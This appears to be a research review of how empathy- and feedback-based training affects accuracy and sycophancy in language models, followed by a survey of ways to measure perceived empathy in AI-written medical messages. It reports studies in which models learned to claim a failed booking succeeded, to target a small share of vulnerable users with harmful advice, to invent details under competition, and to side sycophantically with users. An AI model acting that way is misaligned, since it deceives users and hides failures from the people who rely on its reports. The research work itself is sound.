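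*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a training method that made models both safer and warmer, so warmth need not make a model more compliant with harmful requests. But MMLU scores fell modestly in every model.

The obvious remedy is to reward correctness as well as empathy. Shi and colleagues came close to testing this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reward depended mostly on an AI judge's empathy score, with a smaller part for general quality, including accuracy. The model's empathy score on counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score from 26% to 20%. Its MedQA score rose by two points, and its TruthfulQA score didn't change.

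The judge had no reference answers, so it could reward a reply that merely sounded accurate. The experiment was also a single training run. Shi and colleagues leave a reward based on verified correctness to future work, and Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question whether joint training can preserve both qualities. OpenAI's GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o in both respects, but comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of any one reward.

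### When a judge's instructions reward validation

Many developers now replace human raters with AI judges, which need written criteria, called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited preference data and found only a weak preference for unwarranted agreement. They also tested whether well-meant rubrics could create a stronger one.

The researchers searched 3,602 values for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophancy and chose 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but some of the rubrics came close to requiring it. The one emphasising social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

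A 3-billion-parameter Llama then trained for 1,000 steps under each rubric. At each step, the judge scored several replies to the same prompt, and each reply's training signal was

A = (its score − the group's average score) / the spread of scores in the group

Because of the division, small differences can matter as much as large ones. If three replies score 70 and the fourth scores 71, the fourth is reinforced almost as strongly as if it had scored 90. A judge with a slight but steady preference for validation can therefore have a considerable effect.

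After training, models under the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under the opposite rubrics, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The rate was 37.9% for models trained with a judge that had no particular value to promote, only about two points lower than under the emphasised rubrics. The gap between the emphasised and opposite rubrics was still growing, up from 1.66 points at step 500. The emphasised rubrics gave the higher rate for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

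These values were a deliberately bad selection. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. The wording of a rubric probably matters more than the name of the value. A rubric for empathy could reward a reply that acknowledges the patient's worry and then tells her about the lisinopril, or it could reward one that tells her she is right.

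### Training on simulated thumbs

In an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

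The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning the weather. Adding standard safety data also helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

In a therapy scenario, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from their background details and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change, so an operator relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

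These scenarios show what can happen when ratings reward harm, but they don't measure how often real ratings do. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and they admit that the feedback in one was unrealistic. They did find the same general pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

### Competing for a simulated audience

A year later, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested less contrived goals. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini gave their thoughts and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the personas' thoughts.

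With the comments included, the trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material and for harmful content:

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
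| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

El and Zou mostly report relative increases, which make some of these changes sound much larger. Their "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is an increase in Llama's rate from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. People checked only 20 examples of each problem to validate GPT-4o's judgements, which is too few to confirm such a small difference. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which is harder to dismiss, but Llama's fell.

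One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. Another raised a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80. The models' prompts included an instruction to stay truthful, but the audience saw only the competing messages, so it could not penalise plausible inventions.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they replaced the personas' life stories with facts such as age, income and education, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average. Campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Because the results changed with the description of the personas, they are weak evidence of what real readers would reward.

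### Real raters, simulated raters and deployed systems

El and Zou checked one result with people, who chose the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Success with a simulated audience can therefore carry over to real people, at least for product descriptions.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on real people's ratings. About 1,500 participants in 75 countries had chatted with AI models and rated the replies to their own messages, so they were first-party raters. Two years later, 530 of them returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which.

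Participants preferred the models trained on ratings to the original Llama. But those models were more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Tailoring a model to each person's ratings added little to training on everyone's ratings together. This experiment is closer to an operator's situation than any of the simulations, although the participants, unlike most recipients, had agreed to rate replies.

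Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real users did, but they were far worse at predicting individual judgements. They also raised different topics, resembled one another too closely and were more swayed by a model's position on the screen.

Operators may therefore be able to use simulated audiences to predict which of two models people will like better on average. Simulated audiences are much less reliable for questions that depend on a few unusual people, such as whether a deployed chatbot would learn to single out the most gullible 2% of its users. Real recipients can also discover that a flight was never booked and complain, which could discourage a lie that a short simulation rewards.

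Apart from the warmth study and a check on Gemma, nearly all these training experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models know more and may be better at combining a kind tone with a correction. But GPT-4o also lost accuracy in the warmth study, so size alone didn't remove the problem. Today's leading models are much stronger than GPT-4o, and their developers combine many rewards and safety checks, so the percentages here are poor estimates of how those models behave.

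These experiments may be more relevant to an operator that adapts an existing model itself. Ibrahim and colleagues expect many makers of companionship and counselling apps to use fine-tuning much like theirs. A hospital that trained a model on warmer versions of its old replies to patients would be doing something similar, perhaps without a large developer's tests to catch the errors. Meta's live trial of training on heart reactions didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show how such training affects it.

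## How perceived empathy is measured

Shi and colleagues had an AI judge score their models for empathy, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked people whether the trained models sounded warmer. Other researchers use patient questionnaires, scales for chatbots, or coders who look for empathic acts on a list. These methods don't all measure the same thing, so whether one message counts as "more empathetic" than another depends on who judged the messages and what question they answered.

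### An impression in the reader

Perceived empathy is a reader's judgement, so researchers can measure it without deciding whether the sender felt anything. Readers may find a language model's reply kind and a reply from a clinician who is worried about the patient cold.

Kind phrases don't guarantee a good score. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), employees of a large technology company rated chatbots they had just used. When one user said a list of seven productivity tips was overwhelming, the chatbot apologised and offered three more. The user rated this reply "poor" and called its empathy superficial. Another user felt heard because the chatbot remembered a remark about cutting the dog's walks short.

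People's impression of a chatbot's empathy can also change when its advice doesn't. In an experiment in *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot gave advice on personal problems, using the same instructions throughout. Some people first saw five seconds of visible "thinking", in which the chatbot said it aimed to be supportive. They found it warm, empathic and caring, while people who saw no thinking described it as unengaging and less warm.

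### From one question to ten

The simplest method is to ask one question. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies comparing chatbots with professionals, eight of which used a single question with a five-point scale. The wording varied a lot. One study asked "How empathetic or friendly is the response?", another asked about "empathy or bedside manner", and a third asked about compassion.

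A single question is quick and works for almost any message. But if the potassium patient rates a reply 4 out of 5 for being "empathetic or friendly", the operator can't tell whether she felt understood or just liked the tone.

The best-known longer questionnaire is the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, which patients fill in after seeing a doctor. *The CARE Measure* (Mercer, 2004) lists ten items, including "Really listening", "Showing care and compassion" and "Explaining things clearly". The patient rates each from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), for a total between 10 and 50. If she marks one or two items "does not apply", researchers fill them in with the average of her other answers, but they discard the questionnaire if she marks more than two.

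That rule makes CARE a poor fit for a single automated message, because at least three of its items don't apply. A patient who has received a two-sentence comment on her potassium can't sensibly rate how well it let her tell her story, listened without looking at the computer, or made a plan with her.

The CARE items are very consistent with one another in the setting they were made for. *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93. This statistic approaches 1 when people who give high marks on one item also give high marks on the others. A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure empathy, because ten questions about general satisfaction could produce the same figure.

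Researchers may also be tempted to shorten a scale that has high consistency. *Challenges in reducing the 10-item CARE Measure to a two-item version* (Ng, Sweeney and Mercer, 2026) reports a survey of 1,053 Scottish patients in which "care and compassion" and "explaining things clearly" together had a correlation of 0.95 with the full score. When the patients chose the two most important items, "really listening" and "explaining things clearly" got the most votes, but only 10% chose both. An earlier Japanese team had picked a different pair, whose correlation with the full score was 0.98 in Japan and 0.81 in Scotland.

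Ng and colleagues advise against a two-item version. Their results also show that a high correlation with the total score proves little. If patients give similar marks on every item, almost any two items will predict the total, even ones that few patients care about.

Even a good questionnaire needs many respondents. *How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability* covers 252 patients' CARE ratings of nine Japanese doctors. It estimates that each doctor needs about 38 ratings for a reliability of 0.8, where 1 would mean that the averages reflected only real differences between doctors. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of n ratings is

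nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the reliability of one rating. For 38 ratings to give 0.8, ρ must be about 0.095, so less than a tenth of the variation in single ratings came from differences between doctors. Ten ratings would give a reliability of only 0.51. Two versions of a prompt may well differ less than two doctors do, in which case an operator would need more ratings to tell them apart.

### Scales for technology

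Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, argued that people may not judge a machine's empathy the way they judge a person's. They started with 100 candidate statements from interviews with experts, narrowed them down using ratings from 324 people, then chose and tested the final ten with another 396. Users rate each statement on a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

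Six statements measure emotional responsiveness (ER), such as "The system considered my mental state" and "The system sympathized with me." The other four measure understanding and trust (UT), such as "The system understood my needs" and "I trusted the system." The total score is

PETS = 0.6 × average ER + 0.4 × average UT

The weights make all ten statements count equally. A system that averages 70 for responsiveness and 50 for understanding and trust scores 62.

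The scale's alpha was 0.96, and 51 people who repeated it 12 weeks later gave very similar scores (the intraclass correlation was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, participants watched videos of systems that were either plainly empathic or purely functional. It is much easier to score a sympathetic robot and a notification window consistently than two decent drafts of the same reply. Every statement in the scale is also positive, so people who tend to agree with statements will raise the score.

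The trust item makes it hard for an operator to measure empathy separately from accuracy. If the potassium patient trusts a warm reply that omits her lisinopril, her trust raises the reply's empathy score.

Scores may not be comparable across languages, even when a translation passes the usual statistical checks. Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, tested a Chinese version on 200 people and compared their scores with those of 200 people who had used the English version. The groups gave similar scores to the empathic systems, but the Chinese group scored the functional systems much higher, with medians for emotional responsiveness up to 52 points higher. Chinese respondents may avoid very low ratings, or they may interpret an absence of empathy differently. The two groups also came from different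 recruitment companies. An operator that compared raw scores between countries could mistake any of these effects for a difference in message quality.

### Feeling heard, reply by reply

Other questions are about a response's effect on the reader. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, examined a set that uses a seven-point scale to rate how much a response would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. With small changes, a recipient can answer these questions about her own feelings after a single reply.

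Ratings of "validated" and "affirmed" need careful interpretation, though, because a sycophantic reply could score well on both. A patient may feel validated when a reply wrongly endorses her theory about bananas.

Suh and colleagues asked users about seven things: whether the chatbot understood their emotions, understood their point of view, responded appropriately, seemed to want to help, showed interest, considered their circumstances, and remembered earlier exchanges. Their SENSE-7 dataset contains 695 conversations between 109 people and older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). After each conversation, users rated every reply and then the conversation as a whole. Such first-party ratings are rare in this field.

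Users considered empathy relevant to only 46% of the replies, so an operator that requires an empathy rating for every message will collect many ratings that mean very little.

One bad reply seemed to lower a conversation's overall rating a lot. Conversations with at least one "poor" rating scored 0.66 points lower overall on the five-point scale, after adjusting for other differences. Averaging the reply ratings could hide this effect, since nine 5s and a 1 still average 4.6. But because users rated the replies after the conversation ended, a bad overall impression may also have lowered their ratings of individual replies.

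The seven overall ratings tended to rise and fall together (alpha = 0.94), and their average correlated at 0.62 with whether users felt they had completed their task. Users apparently based much of each rating on a general impression of the chatbot, including whether it had been useful.

### Counting empathic acts

In a coding scheme, coders read a message and record whether it contains particular acts, so no recipient is needed. In EPITOME, a scheme that Kumar and colleagues tested, coders look for expressions of warmth or concern, attempts to explore the person's experience, and signs of understanding. They score each as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). Another scheme, Lend an Ear, also covers behaviour to avoid, such as giving unsolicited advice, shifting attention to oneself and dismissing the other person's emotions.

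An operator can apply such a scheme to drafts before anyone receives them. The risk is that the count rises without recipients perceiving more empathy. A model could learn to begin every test result message with "I understand this may be worrying" and earn a point each time, even when the result is normal.

Which empathic acts a study counts can also determine whether people or AI score higher. In one of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, dermatologists used more empathic language in total than Google's Med-PaLM 2, but the model expressed compassion more often.

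| Method | Fit for a single automated message | Fit for a whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | Good, but the answer is vague | Good, but the answer is vague |
| CARE | Poor, since several items need a consultation | Good for a consultation |
| PETS | Fair for a personal reply, poor for a routine notice | Good |
| Feeling-heard questions | Good if the message answers something personal | Good |
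| SENSE-7 questions | Fair, except for memory of earlier exchanges | Good |
| Coding schemes | Good for expressions of concern, poor for exploring feelings | Good |

None of the longer scales suits a notice that a clinic will close early on Friday. It would probably be enough to ask recipients whether the notice seemed considerate and check that they know when to come.

### What the pooled comparison means

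Howcroft and colleagues combined 13 of their 15 studies, all using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Because the studies used different rating scales, they converted each result to a standardised mean difference, the gap between the average ratings of AI and human replies divided by the ratings' standard deviation. The pooled difference was 0.87 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen clinician's reply about 73% of the time.

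Only one of the 15 studies used a validated instrument. The other 14 used custom questions, counts or other untested tools. Standardising puts their results into the same units, but friendliness, compassion and understanding are still different qualities. The pooled figure is therefore an average of several related impressions rather than a measure of any one of them.

The individual results ranged from 0.99 in favour of the clinicians to 2.08 in favour of AI. An estimated 97% of this variation (I²) came from differences between the studies rather than chance. The studies differed in their patients, medical subjects, clinicians and raters as well as their questions, so we can't tell how much of the variation came from the questions.

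The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, and a single new study could fall well outside it. The nine GPT-4 studies had an average of 1.03 and an estimated between-study variance of 0.19, so the usual formula for a prediction interval gives a range of about −0.1 to 2.1 for the next similar study. An operator's own messages could therefore show far less than the average benefit, or none.

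Untested questions could understate or exaggerate AI's advantage. Random error spreads the ratings out, which makes a standardised difference smaller. If a question had a reliability of 0.5, a true difference of 1.23 would appear as 1.23 × √0.5, or 0.87. Raters who mistake polished writing for empathy would make the difference too large. Without validation, nobody knows which error is bigger.

The one study that used CARE found the smallest advantage for AI, at 0.15, or 1.38 points on the 10-to-50 scale. This is weak evidence that a better instrument shrinks the advantage, because CARE is a questionnaire validated for consultations, and the raters used it to judge written answers to four common patient emails.

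None of the raters had asked the questions or received the answers in real life. The review is therefore good evidence that third-party readers often found these older models' text more empathetic than clinicians', but weak evidence about how large the difference would be for recipients.

### Whether raters agree

Alpha describes how one person's answers to different questions fit together. To find out whether different people agree about the same message, researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

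κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each call 90% of replies empathetic and agree on 85% of all replies. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.17 (0.03 / 0.18). For scales with several points, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Kumar and colleagues used weighted kappa to compare three groups of judges on 200 text conversations in which one side described a problem and the other offered support. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets: Empathetic Dialogues, EPITOME, Perceived Empathy (the source of the feeling-heard questions) and Lend an Ear. The judges were crowdworkers, three language models, and three communication experts who also co-wrote the paper. Of the three models, the main results use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

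Across 21 questions, the median kappa between experts was 0.58. Gemini's agreement with the experts' median ratings was about the same, at 0.60, and the crowdworkers' was 0.33. The figures varied widely by question:

| What the judges rated | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
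| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Empathy, as a single question | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agreed most about visible acts, such as asking a question or giving advice. Judging whether a reply showed understanding was harder. More raters or longer instructions may not fix this, because averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't bring them up to the experts' level, and an hour of training didn't bring the people who coded EPITOME up to that level either.

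### Where AI judges fail

Gemini did worst at recognising when a reply dismissed someone's emotions, which is one of the failures an operator would most want to catch. In one conversation, a supporter answered a complaint with "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal difficulty as something everybody has. Crowdworkers disagreed about the reply, and one thought it validated the person's emotions.

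A hospital that relied on such a judge might therefore approve a message telling an anxious patient that many people her age have the same result. The wording is friendly, but the judge has to notice that it dismisses her worry.

Gemini's good results may also slightly overstate its ability. Its instructions included three expert-scored examples per dataset, which would have helped it learn the experts' scoring habits. More importantly, people wrote all the supportive replies, so the study doesn't establish that a model can judge AI-written messages equally well, which are often more fluent and uniform.

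For six of the feeling-heard questions, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had received the replies. The crowdworkers' ratings were closer to the recipients' (median kappa 0.33) than the experts' were (0.11). The researchers suspect that recipients and crowdworkers both rated generously out of politeness. That is plausible, but perceived empathy is supposed to describe recipients' impressions.

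Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o read 672 of the SENSE-7 conversations and estimate each user's average rating. After rounding to the five levels, its estimates matched the users' ratings 48.7% of the time. Always answering "very good" would have been right 46.7% of the time, because 314 of the conversations belonged in that top level. GPT-4o could rank conversations to some extent (the correlation was 0.37), and newer models may do better. But users often judged replies by expectations they had never typed, which no judge can read in a transcript.

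For now, AI judges seem best suited to checking for specific acts, such as whether a draft asks a question or gives unwanted advice. Operators should first test a judge on their own messages, including many dismissive ones.

### Designing a sound measurement

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new prompt improves its replies about test results. It should randomly assign patients to the old or new prompt, then randomly choose whom to survey before anyone reacts to the replies. If it surveyed only volunteers, the results would again depend on who chose to respond.

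Random selection helps only if people answer. Ng and colleagues drew 6,291 patients at random from practice records, posted each a questionnaire and sent no reminders. Only 17% replied, with 12% in deprived urban areas and 27% in affluent ones. Earlier surveys that approached patients in the practice right after a consultation had a 70% response rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between two prompts (0.2 standard deviations), the hospital would need about 400 answers per prompt, which means roughly 2,350 invitations per prompt at a 17% response rate but only 570 at 70%. A short survey as soon as the patient opens the message, with one or two reminders, is likely to be better than a huge mailing.

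The survey should ask about tone, clarity and empathy separately:

| Quality | What to ask or check | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Was the message too casual, too formal or about right? | Patient |
| Clarity | What does the message ask you to do next? | Patient, with a clinician marking the answer |
| Empathy | How far did the message make you feel understood? How far did it dismiss your worry? | Patient |
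| Accuracy | Is anything wrong or missing, given the chart? | Clinician who doesn't know which prompt produced the message |

The clarity question has an answer that somebody can mark, so it can reveal a confident misreading. The second empathy question lets people report a fault, which an all-positive scale does not. Someone other than the recipient needs to judge accuracy, because SENSE-7 users' ratings of seven supposedly separate qualities rose and fell together, and their overall impression would probably partly influence their answers to an accuracy question on the same form.

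A second survey a few weeks later can capture what the patient couldn't have known at first, since by then she may have had a repeat test or heard about the lisinopril from a pharmacist. The hospital could ask whether she had to seek more help, whether anything in the message turned out to be wrong, and how she now feels about it. The second survey shouldn't replace the first, because people forget how a message felt when they read it. With both, the hospital could identify replies that comforted people but later disappointed them.

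Finally, the hospital should keep at least one measure out of training and prompt revision. If staff revise the prompt until an AI judge gives it high empathy scores, those scores are no longer an independent test, just as thumbs ratings were not for OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The hospital could use comments and thumbs ratings to revise the prompt, and use the random survey only to decide whether to adopt the revised version.

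A reserved survey is still not fully independent of the thumbs ratings, since a reply that flatters patients may score well on both. The clinicians' accuracy check is a stronger safeguard. The hospital should decide, before seeing any results, how large a drop in accuracy would rule out the new prompt, however much patients liked it.

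## Experiments with readers: what they rate highly and whether it serves them

Few researchers have run a trial as thorough as the one just outlined. Most only show people a message and ask for ratings. These experiments find fairly consistently that readers usually prefer AI-written replies to human ones, but like them a little less when they think an AI wrote them. Fewer experiments also measured what readers went on to believe, intend or write. In several of those, the version readers liked better served them no better than the other, and sometimes worse.

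### Patients' views of AI-drafted replies

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a late-2023 survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Over three weeks, respondents read up to three invented exchanges: a refill request, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. Doctors wrote some of the replies and GPT-3.5 wrote the others. The researchers attributed each reply to a doctor, attributed it to an AI, or didn't mention an author, and the attributions were often false.

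Respondents were satisfied with 85.0% of the AI replies and 75.6% of the doctors' replies. On a five-point scale, the AI replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction, 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for making people feel cared for, the question closest to perceived empathy.

However, the comparison rests on six texts, one AI reply and one doctors' reply to each of three messages. The AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed, and a different set of doctors' replies might have narrowed or widened the gap. Two physicians had also checked the AI replies for accuracy and changed them slightly. The survey is good evidence that patients can like an accurate AI reply, but it couldn't show whether they would have noticed errors.

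### What an AI label costs

The same respondents were 0.13 points less satisfied when they thought an AI had written the reply than when they thought a doctor had. Naming a doctor made no clear difference compared with naming nobody, perhaps because patients assume a doctor wrote the reply unless told otherwise.

Two other experiments also varied the real author and the stated author separately. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, took 65 medical questions from a Reddit forum, each with a doctor's answer and one by ChatGPT. They asked 1,454 people to imagine being the patient and rate one answer. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had 641 people rate relationship advice by GPT-4 and by human writers. All three studies used five-point scales:

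| Study and rating | Advantage of AI text | Cost of an AI label | Advantage of AI text when both labels are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues, empathy | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Festor and colleagues, overall quality | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Cavalier and colleagues, satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The first two columns average over the combinations of author and label. In each study, the AI text kept more than half of its advantage when readers knew the true author.

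Festor and colleagues found that the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by about as much as in the patient survey. The drop had a p-value of 0.038, which missed their strict threshold for significance (p < 0.01), and they conclude that there is little evidence of a penalty. This seems to contradict the other two studies, but the studies differ more on whether to call the penalty real than on its size.

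The estimate from the Reddit answers has a different weakness. Ruben and colleagues excluded some participants, including those who misremembered the stated author. Of those who remained, 476 had read an answer labelled as a chatbot's and 978 had read one labelled as a doctor's. If the groups were equal in size at the start, the exclusions removed many more people who had seen the chatbot label than the doctor label, and those who remained may have reacted to the chatbot label differently from those who were excluded.

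When Cavalier and colleagues asked respondents to rank five disclosures, the most popular first choice was that Dr. T. had written the message "with the support of automated tools". This wording overstates the role of a doctor who skimmed an AI draft and sent it, and mentioning a human alongside the AI may not raise ratings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated identical advice as less empathic and less reliable when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a person had. Advice labelled "human + AI" did no better than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone. The label had no effect on how easy readers found the advice to understand.

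Disclosure respects people's right to know who is writing to them, but it doesn't help them spot mistakes. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that labeling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate whether they were true or false. A patient who knows that an AI drafted the reply she received might trust all of it slightly less and still not know that the part about lisinopril is missing.

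### Recipients and onlookers

The people in those three experiments imagined a situation or judged advice to someone else. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a difficult situation of their own, then showed them a reply to it. Participants felt more heard by AI replies than by human ones, but less heard when they believed that a reply came from an AI. When the replies were labeled truthfully, AI and human replies made people feel equally heard, according to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025).

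Third-party raters were more forgiving of AI replies. In the 2025 paper's experiments on compassion, they rated AI replies above those of trained crisis responders, however the replies were labeled. It seems plausible that authorship matters more to people who have just described their own trouble, since they may want a person to care about it, while onlookers mainly judge the text. But these studies used different models, writers and questions, so a fairer comparison would have recipients and onlookers rate the same replies under the same labels.

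Some people avoid AI support even though they like it when they get it. In three experiments reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined distressing or happy events and chose whether a person or an AI would respond. They chose a person 57% to 62% of the time, but in the first two experiments they rated the AI replies 0.8 to 0.9 points higher than the human ones on a seven-point scale.

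In those two experiments, five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. The third experiment used selected good human replies, some by crisis responders, and the AI's advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. Much of the advantage may therefore depend on who writes the human replies. Doctors answering strangers on Reddit may not set a high standard for empathy, either. For a hospital, though, the realistic alternative to an AI draft may be a reply from a hurried doctor.

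In a fourth experiment by Wenger and colleagues, participants described six situations from their own lives, chose whether a person or an AI would reply to each, and later rated replies to one or two of them. This is closer to ordinary correspondence, but everyone received a reply from the source they had chosen. Patients who get AI-drafted replies usually haven't chosen them, and someone who wanted a person to reply may react worse to an AI draft than someone who picked the AI.

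### What well-liked replies have in common

To help explain the empathy ratings, Ruben and colleagues had research assistants score the Reddit answers for 13 features on a three-point scale, without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT's answers contained more validation of feelings (1.81 against 1.19 for the doctors) and more reassurance (1.75 against 1.46). The largest difference was that the doctors' answers seemed more hurried (2.42 against 1.11 for ChatGPT).

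One pair of answers in the paper shows what such scores can miss. A 28-year-old who might have a narrowed aorta had read that people who weren't treated in infancy live to 35 on average, and was terrified. The doctor explained that the figure came from people who never get treated, and that the patient's chances were good. ChatGPT called the anxiety understandable, described the condition and suggested seeing a mental health professional, but didn't mention the figure that had caused the panic.

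AI replies also resemble one another. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, identified ten tactics in replies to people seeking support, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings and giving advice. In their first sample, readers gave three AI models average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for human writers with a background in psychology. The models usually restated the person's problem and validated their feelings, sometimes added sympathy or encouragement, then gave advice, information and more paraphrasing. This pattern appeared in 88% to 92% of the AI replies and 61% of the human ones.

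A longer version of the pattern matched 83% to 90% of the AI replies and covered most of each reply it matched. It also matched 60% to 83% of replies in a second sample from newer models. For the potassium patient, such a reply might read: "You've seen a high result and you're wondering what it means. It's natural to worry. Slightly raised levels are common, so try not to panic."

She might well rate that highly. But the pattern has no obvious place for a question, and the models in the first sample asked one in only 1% to 11% of replies. A model that seldom asks questions, like Meta's chatbot after its training on hearts, could easily miss the lisinopril.

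The study doesn't establish that the pattern causes the high ratings, since the replies differed in other ways too. It also can't show how one person would feel about getting the same kind of reply every month. "It's natural to worry" may comfort a reader the first time and sound automatic by the fifth. Surveys that show each reader one or two messages wouldn't detect that change, so an operator with regular correspondents would need to follow the same people over time.

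### Readers' own reports of clarity

Clarity should be easier to improve than empathy, since plain language has recognisable features. In *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT* (2025), Stephan, Bertsch and colleagues had GPT-4 write dental X-ray reports from checklists, then simplify each report in two ways. At a German university hospital, 300 patients each read one of the three versions and answered 11 questions about it.

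Rewriting the reports raised their average Flesch readability score, on which higher means easier, only modestly, from 51.1 for the originals to 55.0 and 56.4 for the simpler versions. Patients' answers differed much more. When asked whether they could understand the findings without help, they gave the original an average of 3.1 and the simplest version 1.5.

Stephan and colleagues interpret this as a large improvement. But the paper describes a scale from 1 ("do not agree at all") to 5 ("fully agree"), on which a score of 1.5 would mean that patients understood the simplest version worst. The paper most likely describes the scale backwards, since the researchers treat low scores as good throughout, but the study's main result remains uncertain.

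The study also used only one text for each version and did not test what the patients had understood, for example by asking "Which tooth needs treatment?" The patients preferred the tone of the simpler texts, although the prompts had asked only for easier language and no loss of information. They may have found plain words considerate, or a good general impression may have raised all their ratings.

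Readers' reports that they understood a message are even weaker evidence when the message may be wrong. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, lay readers felt they understood inaccurate medical answers as well as accurate ones. Simplifying a message that omits the lisinopril would make it easier to follow but wouldn't help the reader notice the omission.

### Advice that takes the reader's side

The clearest conflict between ratings and outcomes comes from advice about personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in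 a park without bins. The top human answer said visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

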